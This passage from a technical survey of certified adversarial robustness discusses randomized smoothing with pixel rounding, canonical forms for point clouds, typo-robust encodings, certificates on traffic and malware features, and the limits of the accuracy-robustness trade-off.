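| ImageNet, ten classes | 58.5% | 64.3%–72.2% |

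Goli and Farnia do not state the radius for these certified accuracies. In their plots of certified accuracy against radius, superpixels also do better than plain smoothing at the same noise level. The number of groups needs tuning for each dataset. With too many, each group shrinks to about one pixel and the method becomes plain smoothing, while too few remove details that the classifier needs. The benefit was greater for images with simple shapes and at higher noise levels, until the noise overwhelmed the classifier.

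The gains may be large because the baseline was weak. Goli and Farnia used standard pretrained networks and do not mention training them on noisy images, which Cohen and colleagues found necessary for good results. Any step that removes noise helps a network trained without it, but a network trained on noisy images may already average similar pixels, in which case superpixels would add much less.

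## Rounding, canonical forms and feature extraction

The R/L rule works for projections and filters, but many other transformations have no finite Lipschitz constant. Rounding maps a whole range of values to one number, but it maps two values on either side of a threshold to different numbers, however close they are. Aligning a shape with its longest axis or extracting features from a file can cause similar jumps in the output.

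A defender can still apply such a map after adding the noise, because the smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier. Some maps also allow a proof of robustness without noise, if the defender can work out every output an attacker can reach.

### Rounding pixel values

Rounding, also called pixel discretisation, replaces each pixel value with the nearest of a few allowed levels. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, give the formula for k evenly spaced levels between 0 and 1:

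T(x)ᵢ = ⌊(k − 1)xᵢ + 0.5⌋ / (k − 1),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. With k = 8, the levels are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, and the thresholds lie halfway between them. Any change that crosses no threshold disappears.

The following calculation does not come from a published paper. Suppose a defender rounds each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to one of 8 levels, then adds noise with σ = 0.25 and finds pA = 0.99. The certified radius is 0.58, measured between rounded images. A value that crosses one rounding threshold changes by 1/7, so if n values each cross one threshold, the rounded image changes by √n/7. The radius therefore covers 16 such crossings (0.571) but not 17 (0.589).

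Those 17 crossings can cost the attacker very little. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 3,072 × 14t of them lie within a small distance t of one of the seven thresholds. The closest value is then about 1/43,008 from its threshold, the second closest about 2/43,008, and so on. Pushing the 17 closest values across takes an ℓ2 change of

√(1² + 2² + … + 17²) / 43,008 ≈ 0.001.

An attacker who can change values only by whole grey levels must make a slightly larger change. About 168 of the values are one grey level away from crossing a rounding boundary, and moving 17 of them across takes the image out of the certified set. This is a change of √17/255, or 0.016. The proof then no longer covers the image, although the prediction may stay the same.

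In other directions the certified set extends much further than a radius of 0.58. If every value lay midway between two thresholds, the attacker could move each one by almost 1/14, a total ℓ2 change of nearly 4, without changing the rounded image.

If the defender rounds after adding the noise, the radius of 0.58 applies to the original image, as long as the winning class still gets 99% of the votes. But rounding to 8 levels removes little of this noise, because the noise's standard deviation is 1.75 times the gap between levels. A value midway between two thresholds is rounded back to its original level in only 22% of noisy copies. Rounding to two levels works much better on images that are almost entirely black and white. With a threshold at 0.5, a black pixel stays black in 97.7% of copies.

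### Listing every image an attacker can reach

Chen and colleagues certify rounding without noise. They replace the evenly spaced levels with a codebook, a list of allowed colours chosen from the training images. Their algorithm picks the most common colour, removes all others within a set distance of it, and repeats until it has enough colours. The defence then replaces each pixel with the nearest colour in the codebook.

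For an attacker who may change each pixel by up to ε, the certificate takes three steps.

1. For each pixel, find the distance to the nearest code, and list every code that is less than 2ε farther away than that. The attacker can bring the pixel at most ε closer to another code and at most ε farther from its own, so no other code can become the nearest.
2. Combine the lists to get every rounded image that the attacker could produce.
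3. Run the network on all of them. If it always returns the correct class, no attack within the limit can succeed.

If each pixel is rounded to 0 or 1 and an attacker can change it by at most ε = 0.1, only pixels between 0.4 and 0.6 can round differently. A digit with five such pixels has 2⁵ = 32 possible rounded images, which are easy to check. The method suits MNIST because nearly all its pixels are close to black or white.

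| ℓ∞ limit on MNIST | Certified correct | Not certified | Too many images to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
| 0.10 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.30% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

The best earlier certificate that Chen and colleagues cite covered 94.18% of digits at a limit of 0.1. The collapse at larger limits is mostly due to computing time, because the program stopped without certifying any digit with more than about 2²⁵ reachable images. An adversarially trained network with two codes still classified 97.2% of digits correctly when they attacked it at a limit of 0.3. The true robust accuracy could therefore be far higher than 4.31%.

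Smoothing the rounded image would not remove the need to list the images. Chen and colleagues found that an attacker could switch 47 of the 784 pixels in the median digit. If each switch changes a pixel from 0 to 1 or back, the rounded image can move by √47, about 6.9. Certifying that distance with the usual 100,000 noisy copies would take a noise level of at least 1.8, almost twice the difference between black and white.

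CIFAR-10 is much harder because its colours don't form separate clusters. With a codebook of 300 colours, the median image has about 300²⁷⁶ reachable versions, a number with 684 digits. Chen and colleagues do not report a certificate for this dataset, so they argue against discretisation there from this count and from attacks.

| CIFAR-10 network and codebook | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
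|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all colours | 95.0% | 4.2% |
| Ordinary, 300 colours, retrained | 94.4% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary, 2 colours, retrained | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| Adversarially trained, all colours | 87.3% | 45.5% |
| Adversarially trained, 300 colours | 87.3% | 46.9% |

The attacker could change each value by up to 2/255 for the ordinary networks and 8/255 for the adversarially trained ones. Discretisation barely helped a network that was already robust, and it helped the ordinary network most when the codebook was too small for good clean accuracy.

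This conflict arises because widely spaced codes make it hard for a small change to move a pixel from one code to another, but they also merge colours that the classifier may need. In a one-pixel example from the paper, one class has values near 0.6 and the other has values near 1. Rounding to 0 or 1 turns both into 1. A larger codebook keeps the classes apart, but its thresholds are so close together that a small change crosses them. Chen and colleagues conclude that discretisation is unlikely to work on any but the simplest datasets unless the network is already robust. Their argument is informal, because it assumes that wrong answers lie scattered close to almost every input of an ordinary network, but their results fit it.

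### A codebook for each image

A single photograph often has fewer distinct colours than the dataset it comes from. A stop sign, for example, is mostly red and white. In *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness*, a reply to Chen's paper, Feng, Feng and Prakash (2020) therefore choose a new codebook for every image.

Converting images to a canonical form can provably help on an artificial version of MNIST in which each digit has exactly two shades of grey, at least w levels apart. The defence finds the midpoint between the darkest and lightest pixels, then turns everything below it black and everything above it white. This recovers the original black-and-white digit after any change of less than w/4 per pixel.

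For example, if the background is at level 60 and the digit at level 100, then w = 40. If the attacker may change each pixel by up to 9 levels, background pixels stay at or below 69 and digit pixels at or above 91. The midpoint is always between 71 and 89, so it separates the two groups. The network therefore receives the same image as without an attack, so accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy. With any fixed codebook, some two-shade image has a shade right at a threshold, where a change of one level can split that shade's pixels between two codes.

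For real photographs, Feng and colleagues first blur the smooth areas, then group the colours of a small copy of the image and keep only groups that are far enough apart. They prove nothing about this version. The table compares an adversarially trained network with one trained on the transformed images. RESISC45 contains satellite and aerial photographs, and Imagenette is a ten-class part of ImageNet.

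| Dataset | Clean accuracy, before / after | Under ℓ∞ attack | Under ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% / 84.5% | 51.7% / 52.0% | 20.2% / 38.5% |
| RESISC45 | 82.0% / 88.2% | 43.9% / 53.3% | 12.1% / 52.4% |
| Imagenette | 93.6% / 95.3% | 76.0% / 80.7% | 65.5% / 72.3% |

The ℓ∞ gains are modest, and on RESISC45 the transformation also raised clean accuracy by 6 percentage points, which probably explains part of the gain there. The larger ℓ2 gains depend more on the quality of the attack. The attack computed gradients as if rounding left the image unchanged, and it assumed that the amount of blur at each pixel would stay fixed. An attacker who deliberately changed the codebook or the blur might do better. Feng and colleagues also ran a gradient-free attack, with 1,000 iterations on 500 images, and found similar trends, which makes a complete failure less likely.

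### Centring and aligning point clouds

The two-shade defence turns every recolouring of a digit into the same black-and-white image. This image is a canonical form, which is one standard version chosen from a set of equivalent inputs. Canonical forms are common in work on point clouds, which represent an object as a list of points in space. Moving or turning the object changes the coordinates but usually not the class.

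Subtracting the mean position from every point removes any shift, because a shifted cloud has the same centred form as the original. Schuchardt and Günnemann show what this adds to a smoothing certificate. If the base classifier ignores shifts, the prediction is constant for every alteration Δ with

‖Δ − mean(Δ)‖₂ < R,

where mean(Δ) is the average movement of the points, subtracted from each point's movement. Suppose an attacker shifts a cloud of 100 points by 3 and moves one of them another 0.2 in the same direction. The total ℓ2 change is about 30, but only about 0.2 of it counts.

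For rotations, the defender similarly turns the altered point cloud to match the original as closely as possible, and the certificate holds if the remaining distance is below R. This requires the smoothed classifier to be invariant to rotation too, which it is because Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction has the same distribution after a rotation. The same reasoning applies to reflections and changes in the order of the points.

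Schuchardt and Günnemann also ask whether these certificates are tight, meaning that no larger region can be certified from pA and the invariance alone. The certificate for shifts is tight. In the ordinary proof, the worst base classifier divides the space with a flat boundary. When that boundary is perpendicular to the centred alteration, the classifier gives the same answer for every shifted copy of an input, so invariance does not rule it out.

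For rotations, the certificate is not tight, because rotating a flat decision boundary generally changes it. The worst rotation-invariant classifier has to average over all rotations, and it is less vulnerable to perturbations than the worst classifier without that constraint. Schuchardt and Günnemann derive a tight certificate for rotations in two and three dimensions, with or without shifts, but not for reflections or reordering.

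The tight certificate helps mainly when the cloud is small compared with the noise. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.8 and a cloud of ℓ2 length 0.01, it certifies against stretching attacks up to size 0.73, compared with 0.4 for the simpler certificate. Real clouds are much larger, with an average length of 10.67 for MNIST digits converted to point clouds and 19.17 for ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional models. Classifiers are accurate only at noise levels much lower than these lengths. In tests that combined rotation with random changes, the tight certificate covered no inputs that the simpler one missed.

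In those tests, with σ = 0.1, ordinary smoothing certified almost nothing after a rotation of 2 degrees, while the invariance-aware certificates stayed nearly constant up to 10 degrees. Ordinary smoothing did so poorly because a 2-degree rotation moves an average MNIST point cloud by an ℓ2 distance of about 0.37, and no ordinary certificate at this noise level can exceed 0.32 with the 10,000 samples used.

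### Where alignment jumps

Centring is a linear projection, so it never increases distances, but aligning a cloud with its principal axes can increase them. One example is a cloud of six points in the plane, with two at (±1, 0), two at (0, ±0.91) and two at (0, ±0.4). The squared coordinates add up to 2.00 horizontally and 1.98 vertically, so the first principal axis is horizontal and alignment leaves the cloud unchanged.

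If the points at (0, ±0.91) move out to (0, ±0.93), the vertical sum rises to 2.05, the vertical axis becomes the longer one, and the alignment turns the whole cloud by 90 degrees. An ℓ2 change of 0.028 then moves the aligned points by about 2.8, which is 100 times as much. A smaller change would have the same effect if the two sums started closer together, so the alignment has no finite Lipschitz constant.

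Schuchardt and Günnemann avoid this problem by adding the noise first. Their base classifier centres and aligns each noisy copy, runs the network on all possible poses and averages the scores. The jumps then happen inside the base classifier, where the theorem allows them.

This order also certifies at least as much for the same R. Aligning first would require the two aligned clouds to be within R of each other. The invariance-aware certificate only requires that some rotation bring the two clouds within R, and the rotations that align them are among the candidates. In the example, the clouds are 0.028 apart before alignment and 2.8 apart after it.

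### Encoding words despite typos

Text does not allow the small changes that Gaussian noise protects against, but a defender can group words as Chen and colleagues group colours. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) defends against an attacker who inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps letters inside words. Its encoding function replaces each word with the label of a cluster, and the classifier receives only the labels. Words that a typo could turn into the same string should share a cluster.

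For example, one changed letter turns "house" into "horse", and one inserted letter turns "horse" into "hoarse". If all three words share a cluster, none of these typos affects the encoded sentence, and no noise is necessary. If a typo can move a word to another cluster, the defender lists every encoding that the attacker can reach and runs the classifier on each, as in the certificate for rounded images.

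If words that a typo can confuse share an encoding, the classifier can distinguish "house" from "horse" only by the rest of the sentence. Chains of similar words make this worse, because joining every pair that a typo can confuse may put many unrelated words into one cluster. Jones and colleagues therefore balance stability (typos lead to few encodings) against fidelity (the encodings keep enough information for the task).

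With BERT, a widely used language model, the method correctly classified 71.3% of inputs against every typo in the permitted family, averaged over six language tasks. An earlier defence that corrects spelling achieved 35.3% against a simple attack. The true gap could be wider, because 71.3% is guaranteed while 35.3% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The guarantee covers only typos, not attacks that swap in synonyms or rewrite the sentence.

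### Noise on the features of network traffic

In security applications, classifiers often take measurements of an object as input, rather than the object itself. A network-intrusion detector, for example, may receive a list of packet counts, sizes, flags and delays for each exchange between two machines. If the defender adds noise to these numbers, the certificate is stated as a distance between lists, even though the attacker edits the packets themselves.

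Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, adds noise only to features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as the destination port or the number of bytes sent. The method excludes features that depend on the server and those that the attacker influences only indirectly, such as averages over a whole exchange. It then writes the noisy numbers as text, which a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters classifies. Because the method adds the noise before converting the numbers to text, the usual smoothing theorem holds for changes to the chosen features.

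Li assumes an attacker who can change each chosen feature by up to 0.05 on a normalised scale. With m such features, certifying robustness to this attacker requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.05√m. The table gives certified accuracy at that radius for σ = 0.25 and two language models.

| Dataset | Features with noise | Required radius | LLaMA3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | 0.187 | 69.4% | 55.0% |
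| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 0.250 | 65.0% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 0.260 | 65.5% | 64.9% |

These results depend on training the models with noise. On CIC-IDS-2018, models trained only on clean data had a certified accuracy of 14% to 21% at a radius of 0.05, compared with 68% and 76% after training with two noisy copies of each example. On RT-IoT2022, training with two copies gave a certified accuracy below 4% at the required radius, so the table's figures for that dataset come from models trained with four. The test sets had only 120 to 168 examples. Each certificate took about 200 runs of the language model, which is too many to check traffic as it arrives.

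The evidence for adding noise only to chosen features is mixed. The largest reported advantage over adding noise to every feature, 72 percentage points, comes from a model trained with noise on the chosen features but tested with noise on all of them. When Li trained a separate model for each kind of noise, using two noisy copies, noise on the chosen features did better on CIC-IDS-2018, by 19 points with LLaMA3 and 4 with Qwen3. On HIKARI-2021 with LLaMA3, noise on every feature did better, with 99% against 82%.

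### What the traffic certificate covers

Some packet edits fall well within the certified radius. If the full range of 65,536 ports is scaled to [0, 1], changing the destination port from 80 to 8080 moves that feature by about 0.12. With 200 votes and σ = 0.25, the largest certifiable radius is 0.456, and the median radius reaches it in three of the four tests on CIC-IDS-2018 and HIKARI-2021. A radius of 0.456 covers the port change if no other feature changes.

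A flag in a packet header is either 0 or 1, so flipping it is a change of 1, which no certificate at σ = 0.25 can cover. Li argues that the certificate is conservative for flags, because an attacker limited to a radius of 0.15 cannot flip one. A real attacker has no such limit and can send the packet with the flag set. Adding more noise can make the certified radius large enough to cover a flipped flag. At σ = 1, the median radius for Qwen3 on HIKARI-2021 was 1.83.

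The features without noise leave a larger gap. The theorem requires them to stay exactly the same, but many edits change features both with and without noise. Padding the packets, for example, raises the byte counts and may also raise the average data rate, which the certificate does not cover. The base classifier could give a different answer after the slightest change in that rate. A certificate with noise on every feature avoids this gap, so its certified accuracy of 57% and 64% on CIC-IDS-2018 at a radius of 0.05 may be more useful in practice than the 76% and 68% achieved with noise on only the chosen features.

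### Noise on the features of malware

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to Windows programs. A standard tool called EMBER turns each file into 2,381 numbers, or features, that describe its bytes, text strings, sections, headers and imported libraries. The defence divides these features into groups of about 50 and makes 50 copies of the input. In each copy, it sets a random 20% of the groups to zero and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 10% of the remaining features. A classifier made of decision trees then votes on the copies.

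The defence did not reduce clean accuracy, which was 99.81% with it and 99.75% without it. Giri and colleagues tested robustness with a program that rewrites malware's instructions without changing what the malware does. The undefended classifier still detected 99.80% of the rewritten files and the defended one detected 99.86%, so the defence had little room to improve detection under this attack.

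A large difference appeared only when the features were also corrupted at random. With 40% of the groups corrupted, detection fell to 84.14% without the defence and 99.60% with it. But the defended classifier had been trained on this kind of corruption, and random noise is much weaker than changes an attacker chooses. It is also unclear whether any working program would have the corrupted features.

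Giri and colleagues calculate a certified radius with the Gaussian formula σΦ⁻¹(pA), which does not apply here because it requires noise on every feature the attacker may change. In this system, a given feature receives noise in only 8% of copies, is zero in 20% and is unchanged in 72%.

A single decision rule is enough to invalidate the certificate. Suppose the base classifier outputs "malware" unless one feature exceeds a positive threshold, and the file's value is just below it. The classifier then outputs "malware" for all copies where the feature is zero or unchanged and for about half of the noisy ones, or 96% of copies in total. With 48 of 50 votes, the method would report a radius of more than 0.2. If the attacker raises the feature slightly, past the threshold, the unchanged copies all switch and "malware" keeps only 24% of the votes. Decision trees consist of rules like this one,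 so the reported radii do not prove robustness.

They also search for the noise level that gives each file the largest radius, which invalidates a certificate for the reasons Súkeník and colleagues found.

Zeroing groups can support a valid certificate if it removes much more of the input, because altering a group doesn't change the vote of any copy in which that group is zeroed. If each copy kept only 20% of the groups, an attacker who changed one group could affect at most 20% of the votes, so a class with more than 70% would keep its majority. When each copy keeps 80% of the groups, changing one can affect 80% of the votes, so even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee.

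### From features back to files

Even a valid radius in feature space would be hard to translate into a guarantee about edits to a file. The radius covers every program whose features lie within that distance, but one edit can change many features at once. If one feature is an unscaled count of text strings, adding a single string changes it by 1, which exceeds a radius of 0.2. The defender would have to bound the effect of each permitted edit on all 2,381 features, and Giri and colleagues give no such bound.

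The conversion is easier if the features correspond closely to the file's bytes. In another experiment, Giri and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the features of MalConv, a network that reads raw bytes and represents each one as a list of 8 numbers. They report only empirical results for this version, but it could support a simple certificate. There are only 256 possible bytes, so the defender can measure the largest distance D between any two of their lists. Replacing k bytes moves the whole input by at most D√k, so a smoothing radius R covers any k below (R/D)². Inserting a single byte, however, shifts everything after it and may change thousands of lists.

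Other malware defences certify the bytes directly. Giri and colleagues cite one by Gibert and colleagues that covers patches and bytes appended to a file, and one by Saha and colleagues that covers edits to a continuous stretch of bytes. Defences of this type classify separate parts of the file and take a vote. If an edit touches two parts, it can change at most two votes, so a class that leads by more than four votes still wins. The defender can check this condition from the edit alone, without working out how it changes any features.

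## The trade-off between clean accuracy and certified robustness

Smoothing requires the base classifier to recognise noisy copies of an input, so the smoothed system usually makes more mistakes on clean inputs than an undefended network. More noise allows larger certified radii but causes more of these mistakes.

### Reading a certified-accuracy curve

Researchers usually report a certified defence as a curve, with the radius r on the horizontal axis and certified accuracy at r on the vertical axis. The curve never rises as r increases, because an input certified at one radius is also certified at every smaller one. For smoothing, the number of noisy copies limits the largest radius that can be certified, and the curve drops to zero there. With 100,000 copies, that radius is 3.81σ.

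Certified accuracy at radius 0 is often well below clean accuracy. A class is predicted if it gets more votes than any other, but the usual procedure certifies it only if it gets more than half. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports one system with 46.8% clean accuracy and 26.8% certified accuracy at radius 0, tested on 250 ImageNet photographs with σ = 2.

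Curves for different noise levels cross. An input has a certified radius of at least r when the winning class has a probability of at least Φ(r/σ), which gives these requirements:

| Radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| 1.0 | out of reach | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 2.0 | out of reach | out of reach | 97.7% |

"Out of reach" means that even 100,000 unanimous votes would not be enough to certify the radius. At radius 0, every noise level requires the same bare majority, and the base classifier reaches it most often at the lowest noise level. As the radius grows, the required majority rises much faster for low noise, until the base classifier reaches it more often at high noise, even though the images are more heavily corrupted.

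Many published tables list the best noise level for each radius. Such a table describes several systems, but a defender can deploy only one. To interpret the table properly, a reader has to pick one noise level and also look up its clean accuracy.

### Average certified radius

Many papers also summarise the curve in one number, the average certified radius (ACR). It is the mean radius over the test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero, and it equals the area under the curve.

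In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius (ACR). For example, a classifier that always answers "cat" is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 test images and gives the same answer for every noisy copy of an image. With σ = 2 and 100,000 noisy copies of each image, every correctly classified image gets a radius of 7.6, so the ACR is 0.76. Ordinary smoothing at σ = 1.0 reached 0.53 in the experiments of Zeng and colleagues.

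A training method can also raise the ACR more by improving on easy images than on hard ones. Raising the probability of the correct class from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.25σ to an image's radius and turns an abstention into a certified answer. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76σ, although the image was already certified at most radii of interest. Sun, Mao and colleagues reached a state-of-the-art ACR with a method that discards hard images during training.

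### Two sources of loss

The accuracy that a defence costs can be split with one extra measurement. Let a₀ be the clean accuracy of an undefended network, a₁ that of a network trained on transformed inputs without noise, and a₂ that of the full system. Then

a₀ − a₂ = (a₀ − a₁) + (a₁ − a₂).

The first difference is the accuracy lost to the transformation, and the second is that lost to the noise. In the rotation defence of Fischer and colleagues, for instance, the blur lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 6 percentage points before any smoothing. If a paper reports only a₀ and a₂, a reader cannot tell which step caused the loss.

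If a transformation T maps a 3 and an 8 to the same output, no classifier applied to that output can separate them. When the defence adds noise instead, the defender still has the original input x. With unlimited votes over noisy copies of x, the smoothed classifier is a fixed function of x. However, its class probabilities cannot change quickly as x moves, so it averages away any pattern much finer than σ.

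Suppose two classes alternate along one coordinate in stripes of width 1. For an input in the middle of a stripe, the correct class gets 95.4% of the votes when the noise has σ = 0.25, but only 50.5% when σ = 1. By symmetry, the exact vote would still be right everywhere, but a system that used 100,000 noisy copies would abstain more often than not, because that sample is too small to reliably distinguish 50.5% from a tie.

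### A class with two boundaries

Under smoothing, a class surrounded by another class can disappear, whereas stripes of equal width cancel evenly. Let class A be the interval [−1, 1], let everything else be class B, and suppose the base classifier is always right. The table shows results for the input x = 0, which is 1 away from the true boundary on either side.

| σ | Votes for A at the centre | Certified radius | Actual distance to the smoothed boundary |
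|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.99% | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 95.4% | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 68.3% | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| 1.4 | 52.5% | 0.09 | 0.48 |

At the centre, the share of votes for A is p = 2Φ(1/σ) − 1, and the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). Above σ ≈ 1.48, the share is below one half even at the centre, so the smoothed classifier never returns A.

The last two columns show separate losses. At σ = 1, the smoothed classifier misclassifies only inputs beyond 0.93, so clean accuracy has barely fallen, but the certified radius has already halved. This is because the certificate depends only on the share of votes, and a share of 68.3% is also consistent with a class with a single flat boundary 0.48 away. At σ = 1.4, the region that the smoothed classifier assigns to the class has also shrunk by half.

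If A were a half-space, such as everything below 1, smoothing would do neither kind of damage, because it doesn't move a single flat boundary or underestimate the distance to it. The losses in the table come from the second boundary, on the far side of the class.

### From an interval to a ball

In a high-dimensional space, a class can have boundaries in many directions. Suppose class A is a ball of radius ρ in d dimensions. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each dimension has a typical length of σ√d, so most noisy copies of the centre stay in A only if σ is below about ρ/√d. This limit is 0.018ρ for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and 0.071ρ in 200 dimensions, about 3.9 times as high.

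With 100,000 copies, the certified radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, so the limit on σ also limits the radius. At the centre of the ball, the radius is therefore below 7% of ρ in 3,072 dimensions and below 27% in 200. This is the best case for projecting before smoothing, and real projections gain less. The best networks of Awasthi and colleagues used only 13% more noise.

The regions that networks assign to classes cannot be much like balls. Networks trained on noise still recognise most CIFAR-10 images when the added noise has σ = 0.5. Noise at that level has a length of about 28, half the diagonal of the cube of valid images. The regions must therefore extend far in most directions, so that most of the noise does not affect the prediction.

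Higher-resolution images can have larger certified radii because they tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues point out that a photograph 224 pixels wide stays recognisable under noise that ruins a 56-pixel version. Averaging each 4×4 block of the large photograph reduces the noise level by a factor of 4, so the large version can tolerate four times the noise, and its certified radius grows by the same factor. However, repeating each pixel 16 times to enlarge two images also multiplies the ℓ2 distance between them by 4, so the larger radius protects against changes that look about the same as those covered by the smaller radius at 56 pixels.

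Real class regions still have some curvature. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko et al., 2021) proves that smoothing shrinks bounded class regions and some partly bounded ones. It also finds that training on noisy images may not prevent this, because such training rewards the base classifier for each noisy copy it gets right, while the smoothed prediction depends only on which class it assigns most often.

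### Bounds that hold for other noise

Replacing Gaussian noise with another distribution does not remove the problem of dimension. Four papers from 2020 and 2021 prove limits, each for a different combination of noise and norm.

Two of these limits apply to attackers whose perturbations are bounded in an ℓp norm with p above 2, which includes ℓ∞. *Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, by Blum, Dick and colleagues, allows any noise distribution. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, by Kumar, Levine and colleagues, assumes independent noise with the same distribution in every coordinate. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, by Yang, Duan and colleagues, allows any distribution, for certificates that use only the class probabilities under noise. *Completing the Picture*, by Wu, Bojchevski and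 colleagues, extends the limits to the ℓ2 norm.

| Paper | Noise covered | Norm | Limit as the number of dimensions d grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and colleagues | Any | ℓp, p > 2 | Noise in most coordinates must grow at least as d^(1/2 − 1/p) for a fixed radius |
| Kumar and colleagues | Independent and identical in each coordinate | ℓp, p > 2 | Radius shrinks as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) |
| Yang, Duan and colleagues | Any | ℓp | No useful certificate beyond a constant radius for p ≤ 2, or beyond the order of 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) for p > 2 |
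| Wu and colleagues | Continuous and symmetric about zero | ℓ2 | Upper bound on the radius with a factor of 1/√d |

For ℓ∞ changes, the noise has to grow as √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. Certifying an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 with Gaussian noise requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. With 100,000 noisy copies of each image, the noise's standard deviation σ must be at least 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is more than three times the full range of a pixel, so hardly any of the image would remain recognisable.

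Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(pA) in any number of dimensions, so an upper bound on the radius with a factor of 1/√d must multiply that factor by something that grows as √d, such as the length of the noise. Under such a bound, the radius cannot be much larger than the noise in a single coordinate. How much noise per coordinate an image can tolerate depends on the shape of its class, as with the ball.

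All four results limit the robustness that can be proved from a classifier's votes on noisy inputs. A classifier may be robust well beyond these limits, and a proof that uses the network's internal structure could show it.

### Is the trade-off inherent in the data?

Some researchers hold that even an ideal defence would have to give up accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* using an artificial problem in which the class y is +1 or −1. One feature equals y with probability 95%. Many other features are each weakly correlated with y, and each is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1.

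The average of 10,000 weak features with η = 0.03 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves the mean to −0.03y, and the sign is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature resists such small changes but is only 95% accurate. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ in this setting, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

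In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) respond with a three-step argument that real images do not look like this.

1. Images of different classes are far apart. In CIFAR-10, the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two training images of different classes is about 0.21, and attackers usually get 8/255, or 0.03.
2. If all inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, a perfect classifier exists that also withstands every change smaller than r. It assigns an input to the class with the nearest member. After a change smaller than r, an input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from any other.
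3. So the loss of accuracy seen in practice comes from the training methods. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues find that networks trained to be robust generalise poorly to new images, and that dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, narrows the gap.

The second step is a theorem, and it does not contradict Tsipras and colleagues, because the classes in their problem are not separated. The attacker can make the weak features of one class follow exactly the same distribution as those of the other. The disagreement is about whether classes of photographs are separated.

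The first step relies on a finite sample. Fifty thousand images can all be far apart even if the distributions they come from overlap, and the smallest distance can only fall as more images are added. Zhang and Sun estimate those distributions and reach the opposite conclusion, but their estimate is also an extrapolation, and their ceiling of 67.49% for CIFAR-10 assumes that the overlap is real. In tests by Bartoldson and colleagues, people thought the class of some images had changed within 8/255. These images are weaker evidence than they might seem, because an attack produced them, and a classifier loses clean accuracy only if natural images of another class lie that close.

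Even when the classes are perfectly separated, a robust classifier may be unattainable. Building the classifier in the second step requires knowledge of every possible member of each class, and a version that uses only the training images classifies new photographs badly. Binghui Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that for some well-separated data, a network's size must grow exponentially with the number of dimensions for it to be robust on new inputs.

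Pal, Vidal and Sulam give conditions for a robust classifier to exist, and Emmanouilidis and colleagues build on their results. For classes of equal size, a robust classifier can exist only if each class has most of its probability in a set of very small volume. One does exist if those sets barely overlap after each is enlarged by twice the attacker's budget. Whether a robust classifier exists therefore depends on a measurable property of the data, although nobody knows how to find the sets for photographs.

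It therefore seems most likely that image classes overlap a little at the usual limits and that most of the present loss is avoidable in principle. Smoothing itself, however, causes some loss that better data will not remove. In the interval example, the classes are perfectly separated and a robust classifier is easy to write down, yet the certificate still shrinks as the noise grows.

### The first ImageNet results

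In 2019, Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on photographs with added noise. An undefended ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of photographs correctly.

| ℓ2 radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

The published table gives σ = 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 57% for radius 2. This must be an error, because 100,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above 1.91. The third row here therefore uses the figures for σ = 1.0.

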